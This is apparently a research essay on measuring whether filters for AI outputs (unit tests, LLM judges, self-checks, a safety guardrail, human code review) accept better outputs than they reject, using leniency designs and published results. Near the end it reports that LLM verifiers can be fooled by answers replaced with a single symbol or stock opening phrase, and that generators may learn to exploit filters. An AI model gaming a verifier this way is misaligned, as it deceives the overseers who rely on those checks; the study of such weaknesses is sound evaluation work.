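*The Selective Labels Problem*, whose main example is bail decisions, introduced a related method called contraction for evaluating a new decision rule. To test a new filter that would accept 60% of outputs, a developer takes the 900 outputs that the lenient reviewer accepted, removes those the new filter scores lowest until 600 remain, and calculates the share that are good. If 570 are good, the new filter's share is 95%, compared with 90% for the strict reviewer at the same acceptance rate.

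This assumes that the new filter would also reject the 100 outputs that the lenient reviewer rejected. The developer can check this by scoring those outputs with the new filter. If 15 of them rank among the new filter's top 600, the quality of the outputs it accepts could be from 92.5% to 97.5%, before allowing for sampling error. Contraction therefore works best when the new filter and the lenient reviewer reject many of the same outputs. It can't evaluate the new filter at acceptance rates above the lenient reviewer's 90%.

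### What has to hold

*Leniency Designs* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2025) sets out the conditions for this kind of comparison, which researchers have used to study judges, doctors and patent examiners.

Reviewers must receive comparable outputs, which random assignment can provide. If one reviewer handles medical questions and another handles jokes, comparing their records won't show whether their standards differ. Outputs can also be assigned at random within groups, as with American patent applications, which are grouped by technology and go to examiners who specialise in it. The tester then compares only reviewers in the same group.

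The choice of reviewer must affect the measured outcome only through the decision to accept or reject. A reviewer who fixes a program before accepting it breaks this rule, so quality labels should describe the version the reviewer received.

**Monotonicity** requires the lenient reviewer to accept everything the strict one would, as with strict and lenient thresholds. Reviewers must therefore rank outputs in the same order and differ only in where they draw the line. Any estimate of marginal quality needs this condition, but the range for the base rate doesn't. In the example, monotonicity implies that the 300 extra outputs the lenient reviewer accepts contain 720 − 540 = 180 good ones, a quality of 60%. If the strict reviewer would instead accept 50 outputs that the lenient one would reject, the lenient reviewer would be accepting 350 that the strict one would reject, and their quality could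 be from 51% to 66%.

Monotonicity often fails because reviewers differ in skill as well as leniency. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite a study of radiologists in which skill accounted for about 40% of the differences in leniency. Some estimates of average effects need only a weaker condition, which is that for every case, the reviewers who would accept it are more lenient on average than those who would reject it. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* examines how even this condition can fail when judges interpret evidence differently.

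Some violations produce impossible numbers. If another reviewer accepted 800 of 1,000 outputs and 760 of those were good, the 100 extra outputs the lenient reviewer accepted would have to contain minus 40 good ones. If sampling error can't explain such a result, at least one condition is false. Coulibaly, Hsu and colleagues (2024) developed a more sensitive test in *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* and rejected the conditions for robbery, drug selling and drug possession in one set of court data. But violations may do little harm. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe a study of judges who decided cases together, in which monotonicity often failed but not badly enough to distort the estimates much.

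### Using human and model reviewers

A developer using human reviewers should assign outputs at random within each type of task and also give a few hundred of the same outputs to several reviewers. The shared outputs test monotonicity directly by showing how often a strict reviewer accepts something that a lenient one rejects. Patent offices and most courts can't run this test because only one person decides each case.

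Each reviewer also needs to judge enough outputs. With 50 decisions and an acceptance rate of 80%, the margin of error is 11 percentage points, so the person who appears most lenient in a large team may just have received better outputs. Choosing the lenient reviewers from one half of the data and measuring quality in the other half avoids this error. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues recommend a more efficient method, which calculates a reviewer's leniency for each case from their other decisions.

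Model reviewers are easier to compare than human ones because every model can judge every output, so outputs don't need to be randomly assigned to reviewers. If the developer releases whatever the most lenient model accepts, it can later observe the quality of outputs that stricter models would have blocked. It still won't see good outputs that every model rejects, and models with similar blind spots may reject many of the same ones. Letting a random sample of outputs bypass the filter would reveal some of these.

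*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* sets a rule in advance for calling a model lenient, which requires strong evidence that its odds of giving a higher score are more than 1.25 times those of human reviewers. This measures leniency relative to people, who may be too strict, so a model that scores higher than they do isn't necessarily accepting bad outputs. If two reviewers accept the same share of comparable outputs but one accepts clearly better ones, they differ in skill, and changing a threshold won't remove that difference.

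Comparing reviewers can also expose favouritism towards a source. Anwar and Fang proposed a test of this kind for police searches in 2006. If officers apply the same standard to every group of drivers, those who are stricter than their colleagues with one group should also be stricter with the others. Suppose reviewer X accepts 70% of model A's outputs and 50% of model B's, while reviewer Y accepts 60% of each. X is more lenient than Y towards A but stricter towards B. If both are equally good at judging each model's outputs, at least one of them is applying different standards to the two models. The test can't show which one, and it misses any bias that X and Y share. Labelling each reviewer's borderline outputs from each model can reveal both the reviewer responsible and any shared bias.

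## What measurements of AI filters have found

Researchers have checked many AI filters against independent labels. Most accept better outputs than they reject, often by a small margin, but a few do the opposite. Several others did harm that simply comparing accepted quality (p1) with rejected quality (p0) would have missed.

### Code that passes a thin set of tests

*Inference Scaling fLaws* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured how often programs that pass a benchmark's unit tests are wrong. Language models wrote at least 50 programs for each problem in HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming problems, and the original tests served as the filter. The researchers then ran the accepted programs on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many more tests.

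The weaker the model, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong. Some weak models couldn't match GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy even with unlimited attempts, because their accepted programs were right less often than GPT-4o's unfiltered ones.

Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models understand the problems less well and so write fragile programs that pass because the tests are incomplete. But a calculation in *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) suggests that the base rate may explain part of the pattern. If the tests pass every correct program and 10% of wrong ones, about 2% of accepted programs are wrong when the generator is right 80% of the time, and 19% are wrong when it is right 30% of the time. A weak model would therefore have a higher share of wrong programs among those accepted even if its mistakes were no harder to catch.

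The quality of accepted programs also fell as the number of attempts rose, even though each attempt is independent of the last. Easy problems drop out after a few attempts, so later acceptances come mostly from hard ones. Suppose that 90% of programs are correct on 80 of 100 problems, and only 1% are correct on the other 20. The tests pass every correct program and 5% of wrong ones. About 98% of the programs accepted on the first attempt would then be correct, but once only the hard problems remain, about 17% would be.

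| Attempt | Programs accepted | Correct among them |
|---|---|---|
| First | 73.6 | 98% |
| Second | 8.0 | 88% |
| Third | 1.7 | 48% |
| Fifth | 0.9 | 17% |

If a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, accepting a program is worthwhile only when it is more than 80% likely to be correct, so the developer in this example should stop after two attempts. With the same ratio of harm to benefit, Stroebl and colleagues found that the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they compared.

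The problem becomes visible only when accepted quality is broken down by attempt number or difficulty. Comparing accepted with rejected programs would not have revealed it, because the fuller test suites include the original tests, so every program that the original tests reject also counts as wrong. Rejected quality is therefore zero by definition, and the accepted programs can't score worse than the rejected ones.

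### What later work changed

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives a formula for the chance of success on a single problem when a system picks at random among the accepted outputs:

[1 − (1 − α)^N] × p1, where α is the acceptance rate

The first factor is the chance that the filter accepts at least one of N outputs, and the second is accepted quality. Only the first depends on N, so extra attempts at any one problem don't lower accepted quality. The decline that Stroebl and colleagues saw comes from the changing mix of problems. It may be better to give up early on hard problems than to set the same limit on attempts for every problem. *Give Up to Get More* (2026) reports that problems with lower pass rates had longer outputs in its tests, so giving up early on them also saves computation.

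Running an imperfect verifier several times and taking the majority verdict can lower the quality of accepted outputs. This happens when voting increases wrongful acceptances by a larger factor than correct ones. For example, if the verifier accepts correct outputs at a rate T of 0.95 and incorrect ones at a rate F of 0.60, three independent votes raise T to 0.99 and F to 0.65, so the ratio T/F falls from 1.58 to 1.53.

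Choosing well among attempts matters more now that models often produce at least one good one. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, a perfect selector could find a successful attempt for 98.9% of tasks by choosing among all the attempts on the public leaderboard. Ordinary language-model judges gave both attempts the same score in 27% of comparisons, so they couldn't pick the better attempt in those pairs.

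### Tests written by language models

Stroebl and colleagues used tests written by people and left open what would happen if language models wrote them. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 19 models write a checking program for each of 222 agent tasks, then ran the programs on 1,566 valid and 3,427 invalid solutions. Every model's programs were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones, so their main weakness was the opposite of the one in HumanEval.

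None of the 19 models had programs that, taken together, accepted worse solutions than they rejected. For the best model, GPT-6-astra, 82% of accepted solutions were valid, compared with 15% of rejected ones. For the weakest, Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini, the figures were 70% and 27%. The benchmark's artificial mix of solutions affects these percentages but not which group has the higher one.

The totals don't show how many of the filters were useless. In four further runs with GPT-6-astra, between 68 and 75 of the 222 programs rejected every solution, valid or not, and these programs caused 93% to 96% of all wrongful rejections. One program for a banking task rejected all nine valid solutions because its list of permitted tools left out a harmless lookup. The model's own trial solution hadn't used that lookup, so its self-test could not reveal the error. A developer can find most such programs without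 quality labels by looking for tasks where the filter accepts nothing.

Some models had negative scores on particular types of task. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, scored −26 points on code changes. A negative score doesn't prove that a model is adverse (that T is below F), because the score counts a crash or timeout as an error on both valid and invalid solutions. A program that never returned a verdict would score −100 without accepting anything.

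Yin and colleagues also report data on marginal outputs, which is rare. On tasks that involve calling the right functions, more reasoning effort led GPT-6-astra's programs to accept 63 more valid solutions and 128 more invalid ones, and to correctly reject three they had accepted before. Only 33% of the newly accepted solutions were valid, not much better than the 25% expected from accepting solutions at random.

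### Models that check answers

Lu and colleagues measured "verifier gain", the quality of accepted answers minus the base rate. Gains were largest when a model checked answers from a different model family, smaller when it checked another model in its own family, and smallest when it checked its own answers. As models became better at solving problems, they also accepted more wrong answers from themselves and from other models in their family. For the strongest families tested, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, self-checking added almost nothing. This may be because these models already check their work while solving, as Qwen3 did in 96% of its outputs. Mathematical and logical tasks benefited most from checking.

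*Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025) gives counts for two sizes of Llama 3.1 that judged their own first solutions. We can use these counts to calculate the quality of the solutions each model accepted and of those it rejected. AIME is a difficult American mathematics competition.

| Model and test | Accepted | Correct among accepted | Rejected | Correct among rejected |
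|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, MATH-500 | 336 | 79% | 164 | 18% |
| 70B, MATH-500 | 485 | 79% | 15 | 0% |
| 70B, AIME 2024 | 25 | 24% | 5 | 20% |

The smaller model solved 59% of the MATH-500 problems, and its self-check raised the accuracy of accepted answers by 20 points. The larger model solved 77% and gained only 2 points, because it accepted 100 of its 115 wrong answers. The gain over the base rate is more informative here than a comparison of accepted with rejected answers, which would make the larger model's check look excellent because all 15 answers it rejected were wrong. The AIME sample is too small to show anything.

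Self-checking can also make results worse. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) tested five small open-weight models, which chose answers to multiple-choice questions and then estimated the probability that each choice was correct. Qwen-7B, the best of them, answered 60% of ARC-Challenge questions correctly. Of the half of its answers that it rated most likely to be correct, 88% were correct, which implies that about 33% of the other half were.

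On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) gave a correct answer more confidence than a wrong one only 36% to 37% of the time, depending on the wording of the prompt. For a filter that only accepts or rejects, this would correspond to a T − F of about −0.27. Averaged over all possible cut-offs, the error rate among the model's most confident answers was 81%, compared with 73.5% for all its answers.

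Of the 20 combinations of model, question set and prompt, five ranked wrong answers above correct ones more often than not. Three of those five, all from a DeepSeek model, were close to chance. Even where self-checking worked, it wasn't always worth the extra computation. When Qwen-7B's answers were ranked by the probability it had already given to their text, 14.8% of the top half were wrong on ARC-Challenge, compared with 12.1% for self-checking. On TruthfulQA, ranking by probability did better than self-checking. The comparison isn't exact, because ranking by probability sometimes chooses different answers.

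### Checking medical images

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, tested six models that answer questions about medical images and then check their own answers. The models accepted 71% of their wrong answers and more than 80% of their correct ones. T − F was positive on average for each of the five datasets, but only by 4 to 19 points. About 41% of all answers were correct. These averages imply that roughly 45% of accepted answers were correct, compared with roughly 30% of rejected ones.

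A few hundred labels would be enough to show that this filter is useful, yet using its verdicts to revise answers lowered the models' accuracy from 41.2% to 38.6% over five rounds. Wrong answers that passed the check tended to remain. A model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if it had written that answer itself, even though the researchers hid which model had written each answer and adjusted for how lenient each model was.

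Solving the problem again without seeing the first answer failed here, although it helped judges of mathematics answers in the training experiments described earlier. The same model usually repeated its mistake, and false acceptances rose to between 83% and 95%. On the hardest dataset, T and F differed by no more than a tenth of a point.

Jin and colleagues had more success with a narrower check. The model identifies a visual detail that distinguishes the proposed answer from a rival answer, looks for that detail without seeing either answer, and then decides based on what it saw. This cut false acceptances to about 40% and roughly doubled the average T − F. When the researchers removed the last step on a subset of one dataset, the filter became adverse, accepting 60% of correct answers and 69% of wrong ones.

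### A prefilter that was adverse only on real errors

Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, studied language models that turn word problems about budgets, capacities and costs into equations for a solver. One filter they tested changes a number in a candidate set of equations to an extreme value, solves the equations again and rejects the candidate if the best result moves by less than 5%. The filter is meant to catch missing constraints, which make the result insensitive to such changes. But the result also moves little when a constraint is present and has room to spare, and the filter rejected 55% of candidates known to be correct.

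On MAMO EasyLP, the largest of four benchmarks, a majority vote among eight candidates solved 43.6% of problems. Applying the filter before the vote reduced this to 29.8%, below the 32.1% solved by choosing a candidate at random.

A test with planted errors would have missed that the filter accepted worse outputs than it rejected. On a panel of correct and deliberately damaged candidates, it accepted 43% of the correct ones and 21% of the faulty ones, so it looked useful. It was then applied to 5,769 candidates that the generator itself had written, of which 1,965 gave the right answer. The filter rejected 3,508 of the 5,769, and Li and Hai's cost comparison implies that about 1,350 of those rejected were correct. This would mean that about 38% of the rejected candidates were correct, compared with about 27% of the accepted ones. Li and Hai also report figures for two other filters on the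 same candidates, which allows a direct comparison.

| Filter | Accepted | p1 | p0 | T − F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge (DeepSeek-V4-flash) | 1,398 | 90.5% | 16.0% | +0.61 |
| Li and Hai's tests based on optimisation theory | 4,675 | 35.3% | 28.9% | +0.04 |
| 5% rule | about 2,260 | 27% | 38.5% | −0.12 |

On real candidates, the 5% rule therefore accepted worse outputs than it rejected, by about 11 points. Several candidates often came from the same problem, but even if those always shared the same result, the margin of error would be only about 7 points. Differences in difficulty between the four combined benchmarks could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it, since the filter also did worse than random choice within MAMO EasyLP.

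Li and Hai designed their own tests never to reject a correct candidate if the program interprets the word problem correctly. The tests raised no false alarms on the damaged candidates. But in use, a language model had to extract the numbers and their roles from the text, and its mistakes caused most of the 316 wrongful rejections. Although the theoretical guarantee was correct, the filter was close to useless on real candidates.

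### Search that discards the right path

A filter can also act on unfinished outputs. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) studies a search in which a verifier scores partial solutions to mathematics problems and the search continues only from the best ones. The paper compares this method with generating complete solutions independently, and counts a problem as solved if any solution is correct.

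Search using a verifier trained to score each step scored over 20 percentage points higher on GSM8K than independent sampling with one solution per problem, but about 5 points lower with 32. The reversal was larger on hard problems, and larger still when the verifier had been trained only on easier ones. On the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, search with one such verifier went from a 1-point advantage to a 33-point disadvantage.

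Filtered search can fall behind independent sampling even when the filter isn't adverse. Suppose each independent attempt has a 30% chance of success on every problem, while the filter leads the search to a correct solution on half the problems and discards every valid path on the other half. With one attempt, search solves 50% of the problems and independent sampling solves 30%. With 32 attempts, search still solves 50%, but independent sampling solves nearly all of them. The average quality of accepted outputs would show only the filter's benefit, so the tester also needs to count the problems on which it discards every good option. In practice, the advantage of independent sampling also depends on having a way to recognise a correct solution among the 32 attempts.

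### A safety guardrail's second check

The tiered guardrail in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* handled 970 prompts, and 79 of them were uncertain enough for a second check on the finished response. The second check blocked 13 responses, seven to harmful prompts and six to benign ones. It released the other 66, of which 29 were to harmful prompts and 37 to benign ones.

If we count a response to a benign prompt as good, 56% of accepted responses were good, compared with 46% of rejected ones. The 10-point difference has a margin of error of about 30 points, so the reviewer could be accepting better responses than it rejects, worse ones, or equally good ones. Confirming a gap of this size would take about 400 responses from each group. At 13 blocked responses per 970 prompts, collecting 400 blocked responses would take around 30,000 prompts.

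The prompt's label is also an imperfect measure of whether the response is harmful. A manual check of the 13 blocked responses found seven harmful and six safe (46%). In a separate sample of 40 unfiltered answers to harmful prompts, six were safe. If the released responses to harmful prompts were safe equally often, about 62% of all accepted responses would be safe. With only 13 blocked responses, that is still too close to 46% to show whether the filter accepts worse outputs than it rejects.

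Testing the guardrail as a whole would hide this uncertainty. The first check blocked 662 prompts, only one of them benign. Across both checks, benign prompts accounted for 86% of delivered answers and 1% of blocked cases. Nearly all of that difference comes from the first check. The second prevented seven answers to harmful prompts and six to benign ones.

### Human review of AI-written code

Software projects keep public records of which proposed changes their maintainers accept, but those records are better evidence of acceptance than of quality. The acceptance rates are also hard to interpret. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) studied changes to the code that sets up servers and networks. Projects accepted 87.4% of changes from agents whose involvement wasn't disclosed and 78.9% of human changes. Within the same project, and after adjusting for size,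 tool and month, these agents' acceptance rate was 4 percentage points lower than that of humans. The undisclosed agents apparently worked more often in projects that accept most changes.

Acceptance rates also depend on who has permission to accept a change. In five projects covered by *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), maintainers accepted 41% of agents' performance fixes and 80% of human ones. But many human authors accepted their own changes without anyone else's approval. Counting only changes accepted by another person, the rates were 39% for agents and 35% for humans. One project accepted a deletion from a human author, but the same deletion stalled when a bot account proposed it.

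Rejection is also weak evidence of bad code. Most of the rejections examined in *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) were for reasons to do with the project, such as another developer having already made the change. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises research in which the main reasons for rejection include abandoned reviews and duplicates, as well as failed builds and tests. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports a manual inspection of 717 agent-written changes and concludes that acceptance and rejection alone are not enough to judge an agent.

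Rejecting changes as duplicates or through neglect would distort a comparison of quality. Suppose 800 of 1,000 changes are good. Maintainers reject 140 as duplicates or through neglect, regardless of quality, and another 60 because they correctly find faults. Then 56% of the rejected changes are good, although every change rejected after a real review was bad. If duplicates tend to be good changes that someone else thought of first, a careful reviewer could even appear to accept worse changes than they reject. A tester should therefore record the reason for each rejection and analyse duplicates and abandoned changes separately.

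Projects may accept AI-written changes with little review. Earlier research described in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) found that many of these changes receive no review, but that when people do review AI-written code, they go through 11.8% more rounds than with human-written code. Studies cited in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* found nothing in the quality of the code to explain why projects had accepted agents' changes without comment.

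A blind assessment of accepted and rejected changes by the same standard is still missing. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* provides part of this evidence. Two researchers judged the correctness of 20 rejected changes for each type of edit that had a low acceptance rate, which leaves a margin of error of up to 22 percentage points for each type. Without a larger blind assessment that covers both accepted and rejected changes, there is no good basis for saying whether human reviewers of AI code are useful, useless or adverse filters.

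### How common adverse filters are

The table sorts the filters for which T − F can be calculated or estimated.

| Filter | T − F | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge of optimisation problems | +0.61 | Useful |
| Checking programs written by 19 models | +0.18 to +0.58 | Useful overall, useless on many tasks |
| Llama 8B checking its own MATH-500 answers | +0.56 | Useful |
| Llama 70B checking its own MATH-500 answers | +0.13 | Weakly useful |
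| Models checking their own answers about medical images | +0.04 to +0.19 | Weakly useful |
| Tests based on optimisation theory | +0.04 | Nearly useless |
| Guardrail's second check | +0.05, give or take 0.17 | Undetermined |
| Medical check without its last step | −0.09 | Adverse |
| 5% rule for optimisation problems | −0.12 | Adverse |
| TinyLlama checking its own TruthfulQA answers | about −0.27 | Adverse |

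The adverse filters are a very small model, a crude rule and a method with a step deliberately removed. No strong recent model was clearly adverse over a whole test. Weak filters are much more common than adverse ones.

Two of the adverse cases seem to occur because the filter rewards a feature it should penalise, or the reverse. TruthfulQA's wrong answers are misconceptions that a weak model may have learned as facts, and the 5% rule penalises constraints that belong in a correct answer. A filter can also make this error at only one end of its range, as with the reward models that gave their highest scores to bad programs.

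A filter that is useful on ordinary outputs may become adverse if a generator learns to exploit it. Gupta and Joshi cite a language-model verifier that did well on MATH-500, accepting 84% of correct answers and 34% of wrong ones. But they report that replacing the answer with a single symbol or a stock opening phrase raised the average false-positive rate to 81% for Llama-3-70B and 67% for Qwen2.5-72B, with a worst case of 95%. A judge that accepted 84% of correct answers and 95% of wrong ones would be adverse. The rates were much lower for GPT-4o (15%) and o1 (6%).

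The filters tested so far aren't a random sample of those in use, so the share that accept worse outputs than they reject may differ from the share among all filters. Researchers mostly test filters on problems with an answer key, where good outputs are easiest to tell from bad. Filters for essays, advice or large software projects have to judge qualities that are harder to define, and there is far less evidence on how often they accept the worse outputs.
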